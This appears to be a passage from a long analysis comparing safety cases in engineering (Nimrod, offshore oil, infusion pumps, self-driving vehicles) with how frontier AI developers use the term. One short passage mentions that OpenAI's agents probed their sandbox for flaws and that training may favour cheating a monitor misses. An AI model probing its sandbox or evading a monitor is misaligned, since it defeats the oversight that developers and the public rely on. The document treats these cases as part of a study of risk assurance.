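| Document-centred view | The team aims to produce a document, not a convincing argument | Those involved treated it as paperwork |
| Approximation to the truth | A tidy claim covers up loose ends | BAE gave the impression that it had finished, with 40% of hazards open |
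| Prescriptive safety case | Authors fill in a familiar format and stop thinking about the system | The task became a "tick-box" exercise |
| Shelf-ware | Nobody consults the safety case once it is accepted | Only one computer terminal, at a BAE site, gave full access |
| Imbalance of skills | Plenty of people can write a safety case, but too few can challenge one | The independent adviser asked no searching questions |
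| Illusion of pictures | An impressive diagram hides a weak argument | Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session |

Railway companies had made some of the same mistakes. After the Ladbroke Grove train crash of 1999, Lord Cullen, the judge whose inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster had brought safety cases to the offshore industry, heard evidence about railway safety cases. A railway inspector told him that hiring consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". Another witness complained that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. The compulsory audits planned for AI companies could have the same weakness.

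Critics of safety cases often cite Nimrod. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, for example, uses it to illustrate a "Paperwork Culture" in which staff spend most of their time arguing that a system is safe and very little making it safe. Haddon-Cave had complained of "paper safety" himself, but did not want to abolish safety cases. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, he called them "invaluable tools in modern risk management". He wanted them to be shorter and easier to read, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft.

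He also wanted the armed forces to write their safety cases in-house, and called for an independent authority to regulate military airworthiness. AI companies mostly write their own safety cases too, but they have not adopted the independent regulation he wanted alongside this.

Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases" to remind authors that their job was to manage risk, not to assume safety. The military regulator kept the old name. Feakins and colleagues cite this history as an argument against risk cases for AI, although Haddon-Cave was proposing a new name for the safety case, not a second document to read alongside it.

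Reform was slow. The Military Aviation Authority later found that many safety cases still collected evidence without an argument connecting it to the claim of safety. In 2016, a study it had commissioned still recommended that it define how to develop an argument-based safety case. So engineers are holding AI companies to a standard of good practice that defence contractors often failed to meet. Anthropic's sabotage reports compare well with the Nimrod safety case on outside scrutiny, since METR read them closely and found mistakes.

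### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis, thinks safety cases have a more basic problem than poor practice. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) uses "safety case" to mean only an argument for why a system is safe. She worries that people making such an argument will look for evidence that supports it and overlook the rest. Andrew Rae, summarising her view on a mailing list for safety engineers, wrote that the regulator who reads the argument may then adopt the writers' outlook instead of challenging it.

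Haddon-Cave had noticed the same tendency and called such safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies. Engineers disagree about whether other approaches avoid it. Leveson told the same mailing list in 2014 that confirmation bias does not affect a company that has to follow a specific process, because the company doesn't choose which information to give the regulator.

This claim seems too strong. A fixed process does stop a company from leaving out an unfavourable test, but somebody still has to judge how severe a hazard is or how quickly a pilot will react, and can judge too generously. People can also follow a process without thinking, as the Nimrod team did.

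Ladkin (2014) replied to Rae by asking why, if the bias was such a problem, it didn't affect civil aviation's designated engineering representatives (DERs). These engineers, often on a manufacturer's payroll, approve technical data on behalf of the US aviation regulator. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, a committee of the US House of Representatives criticised conflicts of interest among Boeing employees who did this kind of work for the regulator. This criticism undermines Ladkin's reassurance, but it doesn't support Leveson's position either, because civil aviation relies heavily on prescribed requirements and processes.

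Another engineer on the list, in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew of companies that had submitted the same arguments about the same equipment under both kinds of regime, and had seen no systematic bias in how assessors treated them. Yet another, in *Measurement + Control*, thought that writing down the reasons for believing a system safe helps combat bias. But this engineer wished there were fewer after-the-fact safety cases lending support to Leveson's position, and admitted that "that's not proper use of safety cases" was becoming a weaker defence.

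The best reply to Leveson comes from Peter Wilkinson, who spent ten years regulating North Sea oil and gas and helped develop the safety case regime there. In *"The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation": A review*, Wilkinson accepts that confirmation bias is a risk, and says this is why the British and Australian offshore regimes put so much weight on rigorous challenge by the regulator. He complains that Leveson hardly mentions this challenge. If he is right, her objection is stronger for AI than for oil platforms, because no regulator yet challenges an AI developer's safety case before release.

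### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "experienced much higher accident rates". Wilkinson objects that she gave no source and that published North Sea data do not support her claim. But the data he points to begin in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regime began, so they can't show whether it made a difference. He acknowledges the wider problem that major accidents are rare and have many causes.

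Accident records can show little about whether safety cases reduce risk. Consider a hypothetical industry with 200 platforms, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major accident in a given year. The industry can expect two accidents over ten years, or one if safety cases halve the risk. It would have at most one accident in about 74% of such decades with safety cases, and in about 41% without them. A regulator who saw a single accident in ten years could not tell whether safety cases had halved the risk.

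Researchers have therefore mostly asked people what they think. A 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which Wilkinson quotes, found good support for the view that Britain's offshore rules had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations in such a structured way before. Opinion was more divided on whether safety culture had improved, and some companies questioned the cost.

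In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins of York reviewed the later research and judged the evidence for the value of safety cases to be poor. The main study, which NASA published in 2017, relied on interviews and on literature that contained very little systematic testing. Practitioners tended to like safety cases, but people who have spent years writing them are not neutral judges of their value. The three researchers also pointed out that most other safety methods have no better evidence, so the useful comparison is between a safety case and whatever else the same money would buy.

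The York researchers sketch a study that would make this comparison. Engineers would assure a piece of aircraft software using either a structured safety case, a detailed hazard log alone, or the documents that an existing software standard requires. Researchers would first assess how well the engineers understood the ways software failures could lead to accidents, then count the safety incidents the software caused over five years. The York researchers suggest that a more rigorous argument would make little difference to a conventional braking system but might reduce incidents in an aircraft that taxis itself. Nobody seems to have run the study, which would be expensive.

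The second half of their hypothesis fits the McDermid Square, a rule of thumb from a 2007 edition of the British defence standard. Under this rule, less familiar problems and solutions should have more extensive argument and evidence, checked by more independent people. A frontier model is about as unfamiliar as a system can be in both respects. AI developers would therefore need more argument and more independent checking than the makers of a braking system, though the rule is untested.

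Engineers therefore can't show that an AI company would have fewer accidents if it copied their entire practice. They have somewhat better support for the narrower claim that having to search for hazards systematically makes companies notice things they had overlooked. That search is the part of the practice AI developers most often leave out.

### Security cases

Security engineers borrowed the safety case in the 2000s to argue that a system could withstand attack. Rob Alexander, Richard Hawkins and Tim Kelly of York reviewed the idea in 2011 and warned of "practical challenges in moving to security cases" and "significant differences" between safety and traditional security, in passages that Feakins and colleagues quote.

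The most important difference is the intelligent adversary. Corrosion doesn't look for the thinnest part of a pipe, but a burglar looks for the open window. Imagine a system with ten ways in. Nine of them fail once in 1,000 attempts, and the tenth fails once in ten. If attempts arrived at random, like equipment faults, the average failure rate would be:

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109

The average failure rate is roughly 1%. But an attacker who finds the tenth way in will use only that one, and the defense there fails 10% of the time. Making the other nine defenses ten times stronger would lower the average slightly without reducing this attacker's chance of success.

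An adversary also shortens the time the argument stays valid, because a newly discovered flaw can suddenly make an unchanged system insecure. Outside review becomes harder too, since a detailed account of a system's defences helps anyone trying to get past them.

The car industry has gone furthest in adapting the method to these conditions. Under ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard published in 2021, carmakers produce a "cybersecurity case". Engineers still describe the system and its surroundings first and then analyse the threats to it. They can rate how feasible an attack is, based on the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires, instead of estimating its probability. Someone independent judges the result when the risk is high enough to warrant it. United Nations rules, applied in the European Union and elsewhere, also require a carmaker to satisfy an approval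 authority about its cybersecurity before it can sell a new type of vehicle.

Security certification also shows why the assumed operating context matters. Under the Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, licensed laboratories test a product's security against a written description of threats and assumptions. Microsoft's Windows 2000 earned a fairly high grade in 2002, against a description that assumed well-managed, non-hostile users and casual or accidental threats. The following summer, the Blaster worm spread across the internet through machines running Windows 2000 and Windows XP. The certificate was accurate, but buyers who looked only at the grade could easily have thought it covered use on the internet.

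### Infusion pumps and hospitals

An infusion pump delivers a drug or fluid into a patient's body at a set rate. Between 2005 and 2009 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received about 56,000 reports of problems with these pumps, some involving deaths. In 2010 the agency published draft guidance asking manufacturers to submit an assurance case with a new pump, and it issued the final version in 2014.

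The FDA kept most of the established method. Manufacturers have to consider hazards such as software errors, electrical faults and user mistakes, and relate them to the pump's intended use and where it will be used. A manufacturer might claim, for instance, that the drug can't flow freely into the patient if a nurse opens the pump's door with the tube still attached. Under that claim, the manufacturer would list the ways it could fail, such as a worn clamp, then the control for each, and then the evidence, such as bench tests and trials with nurses.

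The main change was in the standard of acceptance. Most pumps reach the American market because the FDA finds them substantially equivalent to a pump already on sale, so a manufacturer doesn't have to show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. The guidance also isn't legally binding. But FDA staff review the argument before the pump goes on sale and can refuse to clear the pump.

Software researcher Alan Wassyng and his colleagues, whom Habli, Alexander and Hawkins cite, doubted that this was the right direction and argued in 2010 for detailed standards for each kind of product. Infusion pumps are a good candidate for such standards because they all do much the same job. The results of the FDA's approach are hard to judge. Manufacturers have continued to recall pumps since 2014, but hospitals keep a pump for many years, so some of those models predate the guidance.

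*Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) examined six British industries: cars, civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways. Experts in each industry reviewed the literature over about three months in 2011, and a workshop then checked the findings. The regulator was a key influence on whether an industry took up safety cases. Where regulators and companies lacked experience, companies could produce overcomplicated documents mainly to satisfy the rules.

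In their review, Sujan and colleagues were cautious about using safety cases in health care, where safety management was less mature and hospitals mostly reacted to harm after it happened. They feared that a safety case might become another form to complete, or a substitute for thinking about risks to patients. They suggested that hospitals use safety cases to set out their risks rather than to prove to a regulator that those risks are acceptable.

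This advice matters for AI because Clymer and colleagues cited the paper when they introduced safety cases to AI developers. They cited it for the fact that six British industries use safety cases, but in it Sujan and colleagues also warn a seventh industry against assuming that it is ready for them. An AI company that followed their advice would publish an honest account of its risks and the gaps in its evidence, which is close to what Anthropic does in its risk reports, but would not offer the document as proof that a model is acceptably safe.

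### Automated vehicles and machine learning components

Underwriters Laboratories, an American standards organisation, published UL 4600 in 2020 for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. Unlike older car safety standards, it doesn't assume that a driver can take over. It requires a safety case that covers hazards, the operational design domain, machine learning, maintenance and foreseeable misuse. It also includes long lists of prompts, and developers have to consider every item, including those they might otherwise have overlooked.

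Developers must also define safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case is still true. If the argument relies on a car detecting pedestrians from 50 metres away in heavy rain, the company has to watch for cases where the car fails to do so. DeepMind's reviewers found that its scheming safety case lacked this kind of check, with no measurable sign to show that the argument had expired.

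UL 4600 is voluntary and sets no safety threshold. It requires an independent assessor, who may work for the developer if they are separate enough from the project. Khlaaf and Myers West would probably find the lack of a threshold as troubling here as they do in AI. UN rules adopted in June 2026 have since made safety cases part of the regulation of fully autonomous vehicles.

A company may delay a launch to complete its safety case even when the law doesn't require one. Aurora, an American company that makes self-driving lorries, planned to run them without a driver between Dallas and Houston by the end of 2024. It postponed the launch to April 2025 because it had not finished validation work, and started the service after declaring its safety case complete. But the delay lasted only months and Aurora knew what work remained, so it took much less resolve than the open-ended wait that Greenblatt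 expects AI companies to refuse.

York's AMLAS method, published in 2021, covers a single component that relies on machine learning, such as software that recognises pedestrians. Its full name is Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. The engineers start with safety requirements from a hazard analysis of the whole vehicle, unlike the supplier of a safety element out of context, who has to guess them. They then work through six stages:

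1. They define what the component must do for the safety of the vehicle, and where.
2. They turn this into requirements for the model, such as how often it may miss a pedestrian at a given distance.
3. They specify and check the data, for example to make sure that it includes people in wheelchairs and people at night.
4. They train the model and justify how they did so.
5. They test it against the requirements with data that the developers did not use.
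6. They put it into the vehicle and check that it still behaves as required.

Each stage of AMLAS produces part of the argument and evidence for it. Swedish researchers have used it to publish a complete safety case for a pedestrian braking system, though only for a vehicle in a simulator. The method is voluntary and is meant mainly for models that learn a defined task from labelled examples and then stop learning. It adds new kinds of evidence for machine-learned components, but the hazard analysis still comes first.

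### What the adaptations kept

| Adaptation | Hazard analysis | Operating context | Independent assessment | Body behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity cases for cars | Yes, as threat analysis | The vehicle and its connections | Depends on the risk | Standards bodies, with approval authorities |
| Infusion pumps | Yes | Intended use and place of use | By the regulator's staff | FDA, through non-binding guidance |
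| UL 4600 | Yes, with long lists of prompts | Operational design domain | Required, but can be in-house | Standards body |
| AMLAS | Taken from the whole system | Defined at the first stage | Left to the user's industry | University of York |
| Frontier AI | Usually a few threat models | Often broad or unstated | By invitation | Mostly the companies' own policies |

All four of the earlier adaptations kept hazard analysis and a defined context. They changed the kind of evidence, the way of expressing likelihood, or the standard of acceptance. This supports the engineers' complaint, because it shows that a field can change safety cases considerably without dropping either element. The adaptations varied more in independence. Two began without a regulator's backing, so an AI company can't fairly be blamed for starting before the law requires it.

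The comparison is a little unfair to AI developers when it comes to context of use. A pump, a car and a pedestrian detector each have one main job, so none of these adaptations had to cover a product that people can use for almost anything. Windows 2000 is a closer match. Its evaluators assumed it would be used in a narrow setting, but users then connected it to the internet.

Of the older fields, security has the most to teach AI developers, because the cause of harm adapts in both. People look for ways past a chatbot's filter, and OpenAI's agents searched for flaws in their sandbox much as a human intruder would have. Training can have a similar effect without the model planning anything, because penalising the cheating that a monitor detects may favour cheating that it misses.

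A developer that relies on a sandbox or a monitor should therefore argue as a security engineer would, judging the system by its weakest point rather than by an average and assuming that some layer will fail. In some respects it is worse off than a software company. Programmers can usually find and correct faulty lines of code, but retraining a model to close one loophole may open another. Security engineers also have decades of recorded attacks by people to learn from, but hardly any records of attacks by AI systems acting on their own.

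## Who may define the term, and what is lost if it loosens

Carmakers and infusion pump makers also changed the safety case when they borrowed it, but a standards body or a regulator specified what the new version had to contain. Frontier AI has no such text. Researchers, advisory groups and companies have written their own definitions, often by citing an earlier one and changing some of the wording.

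### How the wording has changed

A comparison can start with the UK Ministry of Defence's 2007 definition of a safety case, which Feakins and colleagues quote. The AI versions begin with *Safety Cases* by Clymer and colleagues and the paper by Buhl and colleagues. Advisory reports such as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) then relied on these two papers. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, quotes the companies' own wording from the policies that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had in early 2025.

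| Source | What the author must show | Setting | How safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Defence (2007) | The system is "safe" | "A given application in a given operating environment" | Tolerable and ALARP, under the rest of the standard |
| Clymer and colleagues | The system is "unlikely to cause a catastrophe" | "A specific setting" | Probability below "an acceptable threshold" |
| Buhl and colleagues | The system is "safe enough" | "A given operational context" | No "unacceptable risk" |
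| *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | The system is "safe" | Unstated | Unstated |
| Anthropic's "affirmative case" | The capability threshold is "sufficiently far away" | Unstated | "Sufficiently" |
| Google DeepMind's safety case | Unstated, with one case for each critical capability level reached | General release | "Adequate", in the company's judgement |

Safety engineers commonly write "acceptably safe", as Khlaaf and Myers West do. Most of the AI versions omit "acceptably", but so does the ministry's sentence. The ministry could leave it out because engineers already take "safe" to mean that no intolerable risk remains. Buhl and colleagues mean much the same by "safe enough", which they use interchangeably with posing no unacceptable risk.

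Leaving out "acceptably" matters more where "safe" has another meaning. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) quotes the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report*, which defines the safety of an AI system as the "property of avoiding harmful outputs". A developer who built a safety case on that definition could succeed by showing that the model's outputs are harmless, without considering who acts on them.

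All the AI versions omit the word "application". Buhl and colleagues left it out deliberately because they think a safety case need not be limited to one use. "Operating environment" is better preserved. Clymer and colleagues use the term "deployment setting" and explain in a footnote that other industries call this the operating environment.

The Singapore definition contains neither term, yet the document calls for an assessment of the system's full life cycle and its interaction with the outside world. It also recommends event trees and probabilistic risk assessment, and notes that such techniques are still uncommon in AI. The loosest of these definitions comes with some of the best advice, so a definition's wording alone is a poor guide to what its writers expect of a developer.

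Keeping the word "acceptable" doesn't settle much either. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe over the period in which a model is in use. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues limits the yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 people or more to one in ten million. If the period of use is one year, the ratio between the two limits is:

0.001 / 0.0000001 = 10,000

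Both numbers are only illustrations. But one developer could run 10,000 times the risk of another, and each would have a safety case.

Other borrowed terms have changed meaning too. Clymer and colleagues say they modelled their framework on traditional techniques such as Failure Modes and Effects Analysis, which starts with failed parts. But their method is closer to a fault tree, because they start with unacceptable outcomes, such as a model's weights leaving the server, and ask how each subsystem could cause them.

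The DeepMind clause weakens Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint that the company treats a safety case as a mitigation. Under the clause, general release "takes place only after the appropriate corporate governance body" finds the safety case adequate, so that body can hold back a release if it finds the case inadequate.

### What a looser meaning might cost

Khlaaf and Myers West mainly fear that officials will mistake a developer's safety case for one that meets military standards. In their closest example, the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, a customer chose weaker tests, but there is no sign that anyone was deceived by the term "safety case".

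Khlaaf and Myers West also think the AI meaning of "safety" has brought the word into contempt. They quote J. D. Vance, the US vice-president, who said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building things such as reliable power plants. They answer that safety engineering keeps power plants reliable. They are right about power plants, but we can only guess whether Vance would have spoken differently if AI companies had used the word as engineers do.

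There is also little sign that AI labs' use of the term has weakened engineering standards elsewhere. The United Nations' June 2026 rules for driverless vehicles are still based on a safety case. Weaker standards would be harder to detect in defence because, as Khlaaf and Myers West point out, companies keep their models secret and armed forces classify how they use them.

Poor AI versions of safety cases may have hurt the method's reputation among AI researchers. Bowen and colleagues misreported the British defence standard, perhaps because of these versions, while arguing that safety cases are insufficient. But AI developers aren't solely to blame, since Leveson distrusted the older kind of safety case as early as 2011.

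The clearest loss is that the AI definitions leave out some harms. Clymer and colleagues move from "significant harm" to "a catastrophe" within their own paper. Feakins and colleagues illustrate the difficulty using goal misspecification, in which a developer gives a system an objective that doesn't match what people want. They ask whether this becomes a hazardous event only once the damage reaches billions of dollars, and who decides. An engineer would record the hazard and then estimate its severity. Clymer and colleagues warn that their definition applies only to their own paper, and that others might write safety cases about harmful bias. The Singapore document cites them without this warning.

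Meanwhile, the meaning of "safety" has broadened. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) borrows a term from psychology for the gradual expansion of harm-related concepts. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, intentional aggression by a more powerful child, but now also covers adults at work and acts that were neither repeated nor intended. The paper argues that "safety" has expanded in the same two ways. Engineers traditionally concentrated on death, injury, severe psychological damage, and harm to property or the environment. In AI, the word now also covers new kinds of harm, such as discrimination and human extinction, and milder harms, such as the anxiety a chatbot may cause.

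Extinction is an odd item on this list because it is physical harm by any definition. Fearnley and Habli include it partly because people who worry about extinction also fear that humanity will lose control over its future.

In AI, the meaning of "safety case" has narrowed even though the meaning of "safety" has broadened. A company can count discrimination among its safety concerns and still publish a safety case that deals only with catastrophes.

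Fearnley and Habli accept that the older meaning can change. They think a wider one could improve safety cases, because authors would have to specify which harms they cover and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable. They also record the drawbacks. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that "safety" had come to include "pretty much all values under the sun". Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* quotes a remedy from Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risk: "If you’re talking about deepfakes, talk about deepfakes."

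Developers could easily follow that advice. A document titled "Why this model adds little to the risk of a biological attack" would not depend on anyone's definition of safety.

### Risk reports, assurance cases and sketches

Several other names are already in use. The UK AI Security Institute's term, "sketch", is accurate for a piece of research, but a developer about to release a model needs a finished argument.

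Greenblatt recommends the term "risk report", and Anthropic uses it. The term leads readers to expect risk, but a risk report can stop at describing the risk, whereas a safety case must argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic does state a conclusion in its sabotage reports, though the term doesn't require one.

Khlaaf and Myers West accept the term "assurance case" for goals other than safety. It would suit a narrower claim, such as that a model can't complete a certain set of hacking tasks. It doesn't give developers another term for the claim that a release is safe, because an assurance case about safety is a safety case. "Assurance case" is also an established engineering term, so a developer who used it for a weak argument would be misusing that term instead.

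A new name would address the complaint that "safety case" misleads officials, but it would not supply a tolerable level of risk, a hazard analysis or an independent assessor. It might also make their absence easier to overlook. DeepMind's outside reviewers could hold its document to the full engineering standard partly because the company had called it a safety case. OpenAI compromised by treating the safety case as a "north star", but about two months later it began to describe safety cases as a process already in place.

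In the older industries, the organisation that relies on a safety case usually decides what the term means. The Ministry of Defence can define the term for its contractors because it is their customer and can refuse the equipment. AI developers write their own safety cases and choose the definition, and usually no outside reader can reject the document.

A standards body could define the term instead, but it would not necessarily be neutral. Dobbe cites a finding by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, that the technology industry is heavily over-represented in the European bodies writing AI standards.

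### Two professions and one word

Safety engineers and AI safety researchers mostly train, publish and get funding in different places. Engineers publish in journals such as *Safety Science* and at conferences on safety-critical systems. Research on AI safety cases comes largely from AI companies, small non-profits and a government institute, and much of it appears online without formal peer review.

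The Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity that supports engineering, runs the Centre for Assuring Autonomy with the University of York. The foundation also published *The AI Safety Paradox* by Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026), a literature review on adopting AI safely in engineered systems. York also has a government-funded centre that trains doctoral students in safe AI.

Fearnley and Habli call the scope of AI safety "inherently political", because it affects which risks get priority, who receives funding and whose expertise counts. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York supported their paper, and York would probably gain influence if governments adopted the engineers' definition. AI companies have a much larger commercial interest in how the term is defined. These interests don't show who is right, but they are reasons to be wary when a profession claims the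 right to define a term.

In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2024) thought that progress would probably be neither quick nor lasting until people agreed on what counts as safe use of AI. Governments have not settled the question. The British government requires safety cases of the older kind in defence and has funded research on the newer kind at its AI Security Institute. In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham (2025) report that both governments and researchers have questioned the engineers' focus on physical harm.

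AI safety researchers have good access to officials. Thirty countries, the OECD, the European Union and the United Nations nominated the advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report*. The report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, also chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to Dobbe. Contributors to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) include staff from the British, Japanese and Korean AI institutes and the EU AI Office, as well as researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Center for AI Safety.

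### Dobbe's reply to the International AI Safety Report

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology responded to the Report in February 2025, a week after it came out. He works in system safety, a discipline that Leveson helped to found. Its practitioners hold that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people who run it and the rules they follow, rather than of any single component.

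Dobbe first objects to how the Report defines a system, which is as one or more AI models combined with components such as a user interface or content filters. This definition leaves out the user and draws attention away from remedies outside the software, such as training the staff or banning a particular use.

He then argues that AI researchers confuse safety with reliability, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Aviation weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but flying stays safe because crews receive fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. A face recognition system can work perfectly and still help someone persecute a minority.

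This is a useful warning for anyone reading a safety case. A fall in a model's rate of harmful answers doesn't show that a hospital using it is safe, and a hospital whose staff check every answer might safely use a model that makes mistakes. The weather example has limits, though, because it depends on a pilot having time to react. When an AI agent can act faster than anyone can check, safety depends much more on the agent itself.

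Dobbe also disputes the term "unintended harm". Once a developer knows that a model fails in a certain way, harm from that failure is foreseeable, and an untrained user should not have to catch the failure. He mentions the "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a system they barely control. In a safety case, then, a developer can't deal with a known fault just by warning users.

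Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, and that people who build safety-critical systems should often choose simpler models. The first conclusion goes too far. If safety belongs only to whole systems, a model on its own can't be unsafe either, so his premise makes the phrase incomplete rather than contradictory.

His better argument draws on what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. Steel and concrete limit what an engineer can build, but software has no such limits, so designers keep adding functions until nobody understands what it should or must not do. That is a good reason to keep a general-purpose model out of a reactor's control system, but it is less useful for deciding how to handle a public chatbot, which people already use for all kinds of tasks.

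Dobbe credits the Report with recognising the need for system safety, but part of his complaint is that the executive summary leaves it out. Not all engineers share his approach. He relies on Leveson, who distrusts safety cases, while the York researchers want to improve them.

### Critics on both sides of the line

John McDermid of York, a safety engineer, co-wrote both the Report and *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. Engineers and AI governance researchers reviewed DeepMind's safety case together. Habli's paper with Fearnley mentions the work of Clymer and colleagues as part of a promising expansion of safety cases, but his paper with Feakins and Morgan criticises the same work for departing from established methods.

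Collman, Rogero and Brewer published their critique at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is best known for warning that superintelligent AI would probably destroy humanity. MIRI is about as far from traditional engineering as any organization in AI safety, yet the three judge the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI by the standards of mature industries and find all five inadequate. They speak for themselves, not for the whole institute.

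They compare AI development to walking through a minefield. A developer has to avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting them, and allow for those it can't yet detect. They find that most of the companies attempt the first, a few make some effort at the second, and almost none attempt the third. By contrast, they say, oil companies formally separate known risks from unknown ones, and use investigations of accidents and near misses to identify the unknown ones.

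Collman and colleagues give Anthropic's March 2025 policy as one example. In it, the company committed to making a compelling case that it had not overlooked any threat carrying substantial risk. The same policy left out the danger of highly persuasive models because Anthropic did not yet understand it well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that a well-supported low estimate of the risk would have justified the omission but ignorance does not, and a safety engineer would object in much the same way to a blank entry in a hazard log.

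Parts of their review are out of date because OpenAI and DeepMind have replaced the versions they examined. Their main complaint was that none of the companies stated how much residual risk it would accept or set up a process for estimating that risk. Khlaaf and Myers West regard existential risk as speculative but make nearly the same complaint about missing thresholds, so the objection doesn't depend on a particular view of existential risk.

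Collman and colleagues are stricter about numbers than the engineers. They want an estimate of the total risk to society, including dangers nobody has thought of, even if the figure is a guess. The Ministry of Defence doesn't always require figures, and Feakins and colleagues regard qualitative argument as normal in both fields. A guess at the size of unknown dangers would at least show readers how worried the developer is, but it could look far more precise than it is.

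Collman and colleagues invite the companies to "show their work", but also write that nobody should need a detailed formal risk assessment to see that superintelligence, at the present level of understanding, would most likely end in disaster. A safety engineer would want to see that assessment as well as the companies' work.
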